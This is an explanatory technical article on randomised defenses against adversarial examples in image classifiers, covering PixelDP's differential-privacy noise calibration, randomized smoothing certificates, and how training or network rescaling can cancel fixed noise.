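# Calibrating noise to sensitivity in randomised defenses against adversarial examples

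## Randomised defenses and the meaning of pre-noise sensitivity

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and other researchers have broken most of them. Randomised defenses add noise to the picture or to the numbers inside the network, or transform the picture at random, each time the model is used, so that an attacker cannot know in advance exactly which computation will run.

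In *On the Connection between Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) used a principle from the theory of data privacy to decide how much noise a randomised defense needs. The noise must be proportional to how far an attacker can move the quantity it is added to. They built a defense called PixelDP on this principle.

### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

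A classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A 2019 talk on *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, the final version of the PixelDP work by Lécuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, includes a toy example with four labels. On the original input, the network gives 0.6 to "no ticket" and 0.2 to "ticket 2". After a small change to the input, it gives 0.1 to "no ticket" and 0.7 to "ticket 2", so its answer changes. In a real example from the same talk, Google's image classifier Inception-v3 labels a picture of a giant panda a teddy bear after one small change and a teapot after another about twice as large.

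The attacker starts from an input x, adds a change α, and succeeds if the label of x + α differs from the label of x. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one and usually needs a bigger change. Without a limit on α the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the panda with an image of something else. Researchers therefore fix an attack budget L, the largest change they allow, and measure the change with a norm, a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single size.

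Take a picture of three pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. The attacker raises the first by 0.3, lowers the second by 0.4 and leaves the third alone. Three norms are in common use, and they give this one change three different sizes:

- The 1-norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7.
- The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The infinity-norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

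This change is within a budget of L = 0.5 in the 2-norm and the infinity-norm but exceeds it in the 1-norm, so a budget means little without its norm. The gap between norms also grows with the size of the picture. An attacker who may change each of n values by L can produce a change with a 2-norm of √n times L. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55. A change that looks substantial in the 2-norm can also be very small at each pixel. The two changes to the panda had 2-norms of 0.52 and 1.06. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the larger change is spread evenly over the 268,203 values of a picture in Inception's input format, each value changes by about 0.002, roughly half a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

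A model is robust on an input x, for a given norm and budget, if no change to x within that budget alters the predicted label. This is a much stronger property than resisting the attacks tried so far. A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction is robust, and PixelDP provides certificates for some of its predictions but not others.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. A black-box attacker can only choose inputs and observe the model's outputs. A white-box attacker knows the model and, if the defense is randomised, the distribution of the noise, but not the values drawn from it. When Lecuyer and colleagues attacked their own defense in the white-box setting, they gave the attacker every parameter of the network and withheld only the seed of the noise generator.

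The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the model's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. If a step takes the input outside the attack budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point.

### Noise at the time of prediction

A network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before, so one can cut it at any point and give the two parts names. Let g be the part that runs before the cut, the pre-noise computation, and h the part that runs after it. An ordinary network computes h(g(x)). A network with a noise layer at the cut computes

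h(g(x) + Z)

where Z is a list of random numbers, one for each number in the output of g, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. If the designer adds the noise to the picture itself, g does nothing at all and h is the whole network. If the noise goes in after the first layer, g is that layer. Some randomised defenses resize the picture or switch off parts of the network at random, and these fit the formula only loosely, since they do not add an independent Z to anything. The formula still identifies what one has to compare: the size of the random disturbance at some point in the network, and the size of the disturbance that an attacker can cause at the same point.

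Such a network can classify a picture by running once and returning the label with the highest score, but the same picture can then receive different labels on successive runs. It can also run many times, with fresh noise each time, and return the label with the highest average score. This average estimates the expected score over all possible noise draws, which is fixed for a given picture and network. PixelDP uses one draw per example in training and averages many at prediction, and its certificates concern the expected score.

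The average is an estimate, so it has sampling error. Lecuyer and colleagues bound this error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities. With n draws, K labels and confidence η, every estimated score lies within √(ln(2K/(1−η)) / 2n) of the true expected score. For ten labels and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.10 after 300 draws and 0.01 after 30,000. In their experiments, a few hundred draws were enough to keep a large fraction of the certificates, and a few dozen were enough for easy pictures.

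It may seem that averaging should simply remove the noise again and give back the undefended network. It would if h were linear, but h is not. Suppose that h returns 1 when its input is above zero and 0 otherwise, and that g(x) = 0.1. Without noise the score is 1, and an attacker who moves g(x) to −0.1 drops it to 0. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the expected score is 0.54 before the attack and 0.46 after it. The noise has turned a cliff into a gentle slope. (An input this close to the boundary still changes sides, so a slope helps only those inputs whose winning label has a margin to spare.)

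### Sensitivity

In that example the attacker moved g(x) by 0.2, against noise of 1. Had the same change to the picture moved g(x) by 20, the slope would have been no obstacle. The quantity that matters is therefore the distance that g(x) can travel for a given change in x, and the sensitivity of g, written Δ, measures it:

Δ = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖_q / ‖x − x′‖_p

The maximum runs over all pairs of different inputs x and x′. The denominator is the size of the change in the input, in the p-norm that defines the attack budget. The numerator is the size of the resulting change in the output of g, in a q-norm that the designer chooses to suit the noise (the 1-norm for Laplace noise, the 2-norm for Gaussian noise). Δ is the Lipschitz constant of g for the chosen norms, so an attacker with budget L can move g(x) by at most ΔL. The first version of the PixelDP paper included L in the definition of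 sensitivity, but the final version defines sensitivity without L, as in the formula above.

For example, suppose a layer g takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns 3x₁ and 4x₁ + 5x₂. If the attacker raises both inputs by t, the outputs change by 3t and 9t. The 2-norm of the input change is √2·t and that of the output change is √90·t, so the ratio is √45, about 6.7. If the attacker instead raises x₁ by t and lowers x₂ by t, the outputs change by 3t and −t, and the ratio is √5, about 2.2. The same budget therefore changes the output three times as much in the first direction as in the second. No direction gives a larger ratio than the first, so Δ is about 6.7 when both norms are the 2-norm.

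For any linear layer the sensitivity is a norm of its matrix of weights, here a matrix with columns (3, 4) and (0, 5) and rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Lecuyer and colleagues list the rules for the common cases:

| Norm on the input | Norm on the output | Rule | Δ for this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | largest 1-norm of a column | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | largest 2-norm of a column | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | largest singular value | 6.7 |
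| infinity | infinity | largest 1-norm of a row | 9 |

Suppose the attacker has a 2-norm budget of 0.5 and the defender adds noise with standard deviation 0.5. If the defender adds the noise to the input, where Δ is 1, the attacker can shift the noisy quantity by one standard deviation. If the defender adds the same noise after the layer, the attacker can shift it by 3.35, which is almost seven standard deviations. We can therefore learn little about a defense from its noise level alone.

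Sensitivity is a worst case over all possible inputs, including many that look nothing like a photograph, so it depends only on g, not on the particular picture. For most pictures it overestimates how much a perturbation can change g's output, but the designer can fix the noise level once, before seeing any input.

### From database rows to pixels

The idea of matching noise to sensitivity comes from work on statistical databases. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), Dwork, McSherry and colleagues considered a trusted server that holds records about individuals and answers questions about them. An exact answer can reveal a person's record. If a count is 41 with Alice's record and 40 without it, anyone who knows the other records can work out hers. The server therefore adds random noise to the true answer. The amount of noise it needs depends on the question's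 sensitivity, which Dwork and colleagues defined as the largest amount by which altering a single record can change the true answer. They already described this as a Lipschitz condition, with distance between databases measured by the number of records that differ.

Counting the people with some property has sensitivity 1. A histogram, which counts how many people fall into each of several bins, has sensitivity 2 in the 1-norm, because moving one person to another bin lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. The sensitivity is 2 for any number of bins, whereas earlier methods used noise that grew with the number of bins. Calibrating noise to sensitivity can therefore lower the noise as well as raise it.

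For a question with sensitivity S, Dwork and colleagues draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero, whose scale is S/ε. (Their paper calls this scale the standard deviation, which is in fact √2 times larger. The PixelDP formulas include the √2.) The number ε expresses how much leakage the server tolerates. If ε is 0.1, the count needs noise of scale 10, and the probability of any published answer can then differ by at most a factor of e^0.1, about 1.105, between the database with Alice's true record and one with that record altered. The 2006 paper named this property ε-indistinguishability. In the journal version Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, use the name that has since become standard, differential privacy. PixelDP relies on a slightly looser form with a second parameter,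 δ, a small probability that one adds to the bound. A randomised computation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs d and d′ and any set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) in S) + δ

Lecuyer and colleagues apply this inequality to pictures by treating d as a picture and its pixels as the records. Two pictures are neighbours when the distance between them is within the attack budget. The inequality then means that no permitted attack can change the distribution of the network's output by much, which is close to robustness. To satisfy the inequality, they add a noise layer after g with σ proportional to ΔL/ε. The rest of the network, h, needs no analysis because post-processing a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee.

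A database server uses the inequality to hide a record from anyone who reads the answer, whereas PixelDP uses it only for the stability it implies. PixelDP's guarantee covers the pixels of the picture being classified and does not protect the privacy of the people whose pictures were in the training set.

### The claim about earlier defenses

In the final version of their paper, Lecuyer and colleagues argue that earlier work on randomised defenses had too little theory behind it to determine where to add noise and how much. As a result, they say, some defenses added too little, for example "noise not calibrated to pre-noise sensitivity", and were left open to attack. They cite two defenses from 2018. Stochastic activation pruning, by Guneet Dhillon and co-authors, switches off parts of the network at random, and a defense by Cihang Xie and co-authors resizes the picture at random and pads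 it with a random border. Lecuyer and colleagues also mention the random self-ensemble of Xuanqing Liu and co-authors, which adds noise at every layer, and respond that the right amount at a single layer is sufficient.

Lecuyer and colleagues claim that the two defenses had too little noise for the sensitivity of the computation before it, and that this is why attacks on them succeed. For the second claim, they cite a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner on methods for detecting adversarial examples. The attacks on the two defenses appear in a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which Lecuyer and colleagues cite elsewhere.

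## Why the noise must grow with the sensitivity

An attacker with budget L can move g(x) by at most ΔL, and the network then adds noise of level σ. If the noise is Gaussian, h receives a sample from a Gaussian distribution centred on g(x) for the clean picture, and from one of the same shape centred on g(x + α) for the attacked picture. No h can respond very differently to the two distributions if they overlap heavily, but h may give the pictures entirely different labels if there is little overlap. The overlap depends on the distance between the centres relative to σ.

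### From distance to probability

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common.

For two Gaussian clouds the calculation is short. Draw a straight line through the two centres and call the distance between them D. At right angles to this line the clouds are identical, so only the position along the line matters, and the problem reduces to two bell curves whose peaks are D apart. The event that separates them best is landing on the clean side of the midpoint, because the clean curve is the higher one everywhere on that side. A value from the clean cloud lands there with probability Φ(D/2σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. A value from the attacked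 cloud lands there with probability 1 − Φ(D/2σ). Since D is at most ΔL, the total variation distance is at most

2Φ(ΔL/2σ) − 1

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for databases, where the two clouds are the possible answers before and after a change to one person's record.

No later computation can increase this distance. Suppose h returns "panda" for some values of the noisy quantity and other labels for the rest. The "panda" values form an event, so their probability can differ between the two clouds by at most the total variation distance. This holds for any h, however many layers it has. If h adds noise of its own, the argument holds for each draw of that noise and so for the average over all draws. It fails only if h has another source of information about the picture, such as a connection that carries x around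 the noise layer.

The formula depends on Δ, L and σ only through the ratio ΔL/σ, so doubling the sensitivity has the same effect as doubling the attack budget or halving the noise. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) calls this ratio μ, uses it as the only parameter of a privacy definition, and proves that no tighter description is possible for Gaussian noise.

The overall size of the noise is a poor guide to the protection it gives. Suppose that g returns 3,072 numbers and σ is 0.5. The noise vector then typically has a 2-norm of about √3072 × 0.5, or 28. But this noise is spread over 3,072 independent directions, and its standard deviation along the one direction that the attacker uses is only 0.5. An attacker who can move g(x) by 2.5 can therefore shift it by 5 standard deviations, which gives a total variation distance of 0.99.

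### The worst case for one label

The total variation distance covers every possible event, but we can say more about a particular label if we know its probability p on the clean picture. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculated exactly how far an attacker can lower that probability. They added the noise to the picture, but their proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, so it also applies to noise added after g if we treat g(x) as the input and h as the classifier.

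Suppose again that the attack moves the centre by D. All we know about h is that a value from the clean cloud receives the label with probability p. Many different sets of values would fit this description, and we want the set that the attacked cloud hits least often. Let t be the position along the line from the clean centre towards the attacked one. At position t, the density of the attacked cloud divided by that of the clean cloud is

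exp((tD − D²/2)/σ²)

which grows with t. The worst set therefore consists of the values with the smallest t, up to the cut-off σΦ⁻¹(p) that gives it probability p under the clean cloud. (Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard Gaussian variable falls below 1.28 nine times in ten.) Any other set with the same clean probability must exchange some of these values for values further along the line, where the attacked cloud is relatively denser, and so the attacked cloud hits it more often. Statisticians know this exchange argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It follows that under attack the label keeps a probability of at least

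Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ΔL/σ)

The formula also holds for the averaged scores that PixelDP uses. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) contains a proof that covers any function with values between 0 and 1. If E is the expected value of such a function under Gaussian noise, then Φ⁻¹(E) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the quantity to which the noise is added. The attacker can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most ΔL/σ.

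As an example, take L = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and a clean probability of 0.9. If Δ = 1, the ratio is 0.5 and the total variation distance is about 0.20. The worst-case probability under attack is Φ(1.28 − 0.5), about 0.78, so the label is still the most probable by a wide margin. If Δ = 10, with the same clean probability, attack budget and noise, the ratio is 5, the total variation distance is about 0.99 and the worst-case probability is about 0.0001. The defender would have to raise σ from 0.5 to 5 to bring that probability back to 0.78.

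| ΔL/σ | Total variation distance | Worst case if p = 0.9 | Worst case if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

A higher clean probability helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 2, a label that starts at 0.99 keeps its majority, but one that starts at 0.9 may lose it. At a ratio of 5, both may lose it.

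### PixelDP's noise rules and certificate

Lécuyer and colleagues published their guarantee before Cohen and colleagues and reached it by way of differential privacy, with the parameters ε and δ. The designer picks ε and δ and then sets the noise by one of two rules:

- With Laplace noise, σ = √2 · ΔL/ε, where Δ uses the 1-norm on the output of g. The noisy output is then (ε, 0)-differentially private.
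- With Gaussian noise, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ΔL/ε, where Δ uses the 2-norm on the output of g. The noisy output is then (ε, δ)-differentially private, provided that ε is at most 1.

The Laplace rule is easy to check. Laplace noise of scale b around a centre u has a density proportional to exp(−‖v − u‖₁/b) at the point v. If an attacker moves u by at most ΔL in the 1-norm, the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(ΔL/b). Choosing b = ΔL/ε turns this factor into e^ε, and the probability of any event then changes by at most the same factor. The √2 in the rule converts this scale into a standard deviation. (In a later formula for the largest certified attack, Lécuyer and colleagues leave out the √2, which is right only if σ there stands for the scale.)

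Gaussian noise has no such uniform factor, because the density ratio above grows without limit as t increases. Large values of t are rare, however, and δ allows for them.

With ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and L = 0.1, the Gaussian rule gives a noise level of about 0.25 when Δ = 1 and about 2.5 when Δ = 10. If the designer kept the noise at 0.25 with Δ = 10, the same guarantee would cover only attacks up to size 0.01.

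Differential privacy concerns the probabilities of events, while PixelDP's classifier compares expected scores, so Lécuyer and colleagues need a lemma to connect them. Let A(x) be a randomised output between 0 and b that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and let x′ be any input that the attacker can reach from x. Then

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + bδ

The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a quantity between 0 and b equals the integral, from t = 0 to t = b, of the probability that the quantity exceeds t. For each t, the privacy inequality gives P(A(x) > t) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) > t) + δ. Integrating both sides gives the lemma, since the constant δ integrates to bδ. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so b = 1.

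The certificate follows from two applications of the lemma. Write E_k for the winning label's expected score on the clean picture and E_i for the highest expected score among the others. Under attack, the winner keeps at least (E_k − δ)/e^ε and no rival can rise above e^ε·E_i + δ. The winner stays ahead if the first number exceeds the second, which one can rearrange as

E_k > e^(2ε) · E_i + (1 + e^ε)δ

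For ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the condition is E_k > 7.39·E_i + 0.19. With only two labels, whose scores add up to 1, the winner needs more than 0.90. With many labels, it may need much less. For example, a score of 0.56 is enough if the strongest rival has 0.05. PixelDP can only estimate these scores, so it uses the lower confidence limit for the winner and the upper limits for its rivals.

One can also run the calculation backwards. For a network with a fixed noise level, a larger L means a larger ε, and PixelDP searches for the largest L at which the condition still holds for each picture. The size of the certificate therefore varies from picture to picture. The search has to use the correct Δ, because if the designer takes Δ to be 1 when it is really 10, the certificates will be ten times too large.

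### Tighter certificates

The lemma's bound is correct but loose. For the network from the last example, with σ = 0.25, L = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the lemma guarantees that a label with an expected score of 0.9 keeps an expected score above (0.9 − 0.05)/e, about 0.31. In the exact worst case, the score falls to about 0.81.

Part of the loss comes from the Gaussian noise rule, which rests on an approximation to the tail of the bell curve. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, replaced the approximation with an exact condition. In the notation used here, Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

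Φ(ΔL/2σ − εσ/ΔL) − e^ε · Φ(−ΔL/2σ − εσ/ΔL) ≤ δ

For ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and ΔL = 0.1, the smallest noise level that satisfies this condition is about 0.13, roughly half of what the older rule gives. At ε = 0, the condition's left side becomes 2Φ(ΔL/2σ) − 1, the total variation distance from the start of this section, whereas the older rule would require infinite noise. Balle and Wang proved that for large ε, and any δ of practical interest, σ must be at least ΔL/√(2ε). The noise level given by the older rule shrinks in proportion to 1/ε and eventually falls below this minimum, so one cannot simply ignore the rule's restriction to ε ≤ 1.

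The rest of the loss comes from describing Gaussian noise with a single pair (ε, δ). Suppose an observer sees one noisy value and has to guess which of the two clouds it came from. Each false-alarm rate has a lowest possible miss rate, and for Gaussian noise these rates form a smooth curve. A pair (ε, δ) replaces the curve with two straight lines beneath it, as *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) explains, so the clouds look easier to distinguish than they are. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the Gaussian clouds directly.

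Their certificate follows from the worst-case formula. With two labels, the winner is safe as long as its probability stays above one half, which means that ΔL/σ must be less than Φ⁻¹(p). With more labels, let p₁ be the winner's clean probability and p₂ the runner-up's. No attack smaller than

R = (σ/2Δ) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the label. Cohen and colleagues state the result for noise on the picture, without Δ. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) supplies the division for noise on internal features: a radius that holds for the output of g has to shrink by g's Lipschitz constant before it holds for the picture.

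Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius is tight. For any shift longer than the radius, there is a classifier with the same clean probabilities whose label changes under that shift, so no one can certify robustness to a larger attack from the probabilities and the noise level alone.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which came between PixelDP and this result, bases its proof on Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are D apart, the divergence of order λ is λD²/2σ², so an attacker can cause a divergence of at most λ(ΔL)²/2σ². The paper derives the smallest divergence that could make a different label the most likely one, given the clean probabilities of the top two labels. If the attacker cannot cause that much divergence, the label is safe. For each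 picture, the proof uses the order λ that gives the largest radius.

Their method also improves the Laplace certificate. With Laplace noise of scale b added to the picture, it certifies attacks of 1-norm size up to −b·ln(1 − p₁ + p₂). For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this is 1.61b, compared with 1.10b from PixelDP's condition.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, extended the Rényi approach to noise added after any layer and drawn from the exponential family, a broad class of distributions. For Gaussian noise their bound is again λ(ΔL)²/2σ². They point out that it depends on the sensitivity of the layers before the noise but not on later layers. The Lipschitz constant of an ordinary deep network tends to grow with every layer, so being able to leave most layers out of the bound is a considerable advantage.

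The table below compares the four arguments when the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5, the top label is at 0.9 and the runner-up is at 0.1. For PixelDP, it uses the most favourable ε and δ that the older noise rule allows.

| Argument | Largest certified attack, Δ = 1 | Largest certified attack, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, differential privacy | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Total variation distance alone | 0.52 | 0.052 |
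| Li and colleagues, Rényi divergence | 0.52 | 0.052 |
| Cohen and colleagues, exact worst case | 0.64 | 0.064 |

PixelDP's Gaussian certificate is less than a third of the size of the tight one. It also never exceeds 0.57σ/Δ, even for a label with an expected score of 1, because ε cannot exceed 1. The total variation argument gives a radius of at most 1.35σ/Δ, and the last two radii in the table have no upper limit. These differences greatly affect how many pictures a defense can certify, but they change only the constant. Every radius in the table is proportional to σ/Δ.

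Cohen and colleagues remark that their improved analysis does not involve differential privacy. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) later derives the same tight radius from a newer form of differential privacy, which describes the whole trade-off curve between false alarms and misses. So the link between privacy and robustness was sound, and PixelDP's guarantee was loose because it described privacy with only the pair (ε, δ).

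The privacy route also covers defenses that look at the picture several times, with fresh noise each time, and let each step depend on the results of earlier ones. If step i adds noise of level σᵢ to the picture, the steps together have the ratio

L · √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

Four looks at noise level 1 therefore protect only as well as one look at noise level 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies this kind of accounting to a classifier that first reconstructs the picture with a denoising model.

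### Outside the certified range

If ΔL/σ is too large, the certificate disappears, but this does not prove that an attack exists. The worst case requires three conditions to hold together. The picture must lie where g is most sensitive, since Δ is a maximum over all inputs. The attacker must be able to push g(x) in a direction that takes it across a boundary between labels. That boundary must also be as unfavourable as the half-space in the proof, which is flat and at right angles to the shift. When the noise is added to the picture, a linear classifier has this kind of boundary, and Cohen and colleagues show that an attack just beyond the certified radius then always succeeds. Deep networks are not linear, and they often resist attacks beyond the certified radius.

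Pinot and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, adding Gaussian noise to each picture during both training and use. They attacked the networks with PGD, averaging over 80 noise draws at each step. On their scale, pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the attacker could change each of the 3,072 values by up to 0.06. The 2-norm of such a change can reach 3.3. With σ = 0.5, the ratio of this norm to σ can be as high as 6.7. At that ratio the worst-case formula gives practically no guarantee, but the network still classified 58.7% of the attacked pictures correctly.

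Part of that result may reflect a weak attack, since the same PGD attack left an undefended network with 38.4%. Pinot and colleagues themselves expected averages over many more draws to lower the figures for the noisy networks. Even so, the comparison between noise levels goes in the direction that the theory predicts. With σ = 0.01 the network scored 40.8% under PGD, hardly better than with no noise at all. Under a stronger attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack in the 2-norm, the scores were 3.4% without noise, 29.4% with σ = 0.01 and 52.3% with σ = 0.5. (The larger noise also lowered accuracy on clean pictures.)

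A defender who adds the noise to the picture, where Δ is 1, does not have to compute the sensitivity but still has to match σ to L. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, follow this pattern. Of the noise levels they tried, 0.25 certified the most pictures against attacks of size 0.5, 0.5 was best for sizes 1 and 2, and 1 was best for size 3.

More recent work studies the gap between certified and observed robustness. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes a larger certified radius for classifiers whose own Lipschitz constant is known, because knowing it rules out some of the worst cases in the proof by Cohen and colleagues. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing against black-box attacks and found that the settings that give high certified robustness differ greatly from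 those that defeat such attacks while preserving accuracy. The ratio ΔL/σ therefore determines what a defender can prove but only roughly indicates what a particular attack will achieve.

### Rescaling the network

There is a more direct reason why no fixed noise level can be enough. Take any network h(g(x)) and a number c greater than 1. Multiply the output of g by c, and let h begin by dividing its input by c. Without noise, the new network computes exactly the same function as the old one. With noise it computes

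h((c·g(x) + Z)/c) = h(g(x) + Z/c)

The noise layer still adds noise of level σ, but this has the same effect as noise of level σ/c in the original network. The sensitivity of the pre-noise computation has risen from Δ to cΔ, so the ratio has risen from ΔL/σ to cΔL/σ.

In the step-function example from the previous section, with noise of standard deviation 1, an attacker who moved g(x) from 0.1 to −0.1 lowered the expected score only from 0.54 to 0.46. Multiplying g by 100 changes the two values to 10 and −10. The step function needs no adjustment, because scaling by 100 does not change a number's sign. With the same noise, the expected score is now 1.00 before the attack and 0.00 after it, to many decimal places, just as it would be without noise.

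This change is easy to make in a real network. If g ends in a linear layer, one can multiply that layer's weights and biases by c and divide the weights of h's first layer by c. As c grows, the noisy network approaches the undefended one and becomes vulnerable to the same adversarial examples. A network that adds noise of standard deviation 0.5 after its first layer may therefore have almost any degree of robustness, from substantial to none.

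Calibrated noise does not have this weakness. If the defender sets σ in proportion to Δ, multiplying g by c also multiplies the noise by c, and c cancels from the ratio. Holding Δ fixed, as PixelDP does during training, has the same effect. Without either precaution, ordinary training can rescale the network even if nobody intends it.

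## How training can cancel fixed noise

A noisy network makes fewer training mistakes when the signal at the noise layer is large relative to the noise, so ordinary training tends to enlarge the signal.

### A network with one weight

Suppose the input x is a single number, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The pre-noise computation multiplies it by a weight, g(x) = wx. The network then adds Gaussian noise Z with σ = 1, and h returns the sign of the result. For x = +1, the answer is correct when w + Z > 0, which has probability Φ(w). The probability is the same for x = −1 by symmetry, so Φ(w) is the accuracy on a single noise draw.

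As w rises from 1 to 3, this accuracy rises from 0.84 to 0.999, while the noise measured at the input, σ/w, falls from 1 to 0.33. The slope of Φ(w) falls from 0.24 to 0.004 but never reaches zero, so every training step pushes w upwards, though more and more weakly. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, would stop the growth at a value of w that does not depend on the attack budget.

Training favours a large weight w because it uses one noise draw at a time. The finished classifier takes a vote over many draws, which would be correct for any positive w, so it does not need a large weight.

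In this example an attacker must move x by 1 to change its sign, so a large w does not make the classifier fragile. The exact certificate of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of (1/w) · Φ⁻¹(Φ(w)), which is 1 for every w. But the robustness becomes harder to prove as w grows. PixelDP's Gaussian certificate cannot exceed 0.57/w, or 0.19 at w = 3. The exact certificate also weakens when the defender has to estimate the accuracy from samples. If 1,000 draws all give the right label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that the true probability is above 0.993. That yields a radius of at most 2.46/w, or 0.25 at w = 10.

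The serious damage occurs when the network can use a fragile feature. For example, suppose the input consists of two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 and matches the class in 90% of cases. The second is +0.1 or −0.1 and always matches it. If the designer adds noise with σ = 1 to the input itself, a classifier that relies on the second number is right on 54% of single draws, while one that relies on the first is right on 77%. Training therefore favours the first number, which an attacker with a budget of 0.2 cannot flip.

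If the designer adds the noise after the weights instead, a weight of 30 on the second number gives an accuracy of Φ(3), or 0.999. Training now favours the second number, and the same attacker can lower the accuracy to 0.001 by turning +0.1 into −0.1. The noise should have made this fragile number useless, but the large weight scales up the number without scaling up the noise.

### How PixelDP prevents the growth

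Lécuyer and colleagues warn that training can cancel fixed noise when the noise is added anywhere except to the input image. They write that unrestrained training scales up the sensitivity of the layers before the noise and voids the guarantee, but they don't report how much the sensitivity grows. A designer could compute the new Δ after training and use it to issue correct certificates, but these would cover only small perturbations.

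Training without noise would also remove the incentive to enlarge the signal, but Lécuyer and colleagues found that it led to a certified accuracy close to zero. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network both labels correctly and certifies. PixelDP's proofs allow training without noise, since they require noise only at prediction. A likely reason for the poor result is that h never learns to classify noisy values, so the winning label rarely has the large lead in expected score that a certificate requires.

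PixelDP therefore trains with noise and restricts g. It uses the ordinary loss and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and keeps the noise level fixed. The restriction on g depends on the norms used to define Δ.

Normalising the columns or rows of the weight matrix is enough for several combinations of norms. The layer from the first section, with columns (3, 4) and (0, 5), has a Δ of 5 when the noise is Gaussian and attacks are measured in the 1-norm. Dividing each column by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) and reduces Δ to 1.

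This does not suffice for attacks measured in the 2-norm, where Δ is the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The layer with normalised columns still has a largest singular value of 1.34. For this case PixelDP adds a projection after every gradient step, which moves the matrix towards a Parseval tight frame, a matrix whose singular values all equal 1. The method comes from a 2017 paper on Parseval networks by Moustapha Cissé and co-authors. Their update replaces the weight matrix W by

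(1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

where β is a small positive number. This multiplies each singular value s by 1 + β − βs², so values slightly above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. For the layer in the example, the nearest tight frame is a rotation by about 27 degrees, which does not stretch anything.

Spectral normalisation also bounds Δ in the 2-norm, by dividing the matrix by its largest singular value. In the example layer, this reduces the singular values from 6.7 and 2.2 to 1 and 0.33. The bound on Δ is the same as with the projection, but the second direction has only a third of the signal it would have after projection, against the same noise.

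With either method, the one-weight network has to keep w at 1 or below, so its accuracy on a single noise draw cannot exceed 0.84. Only averaging over multiple draws can raise its accuracy above that. PixelDP does not restrict the layers after the noise, because larger weights there amplify the signal and the noise together.

### Learning the noise level

In *Parametric Noise Injection* (PNI), Rakin, He and Fan (2018) learn the noise level during training. PNI adds Gaussian noise to every entry of a tensor (a block of numbers in the network, such as a layer's weights or its output). The noise's standard deviation is α times that of the tensor's entries. Each layer has one α, which starts at 0.25 and is trained along with the weights. By default, PNI adds the noise to the weights.

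Ordinary training of ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10 drove α down to between 0.001 and 0.009 in every layer. The network classified 92.1% of clean pictures correctly, but its accuracy was 0% under a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. In PNI, doubling all the values in a tensor also doubles its noise, so the network couldn't cancel the noise simply by making its values larger. Training cancelled it by shrinking α instead.

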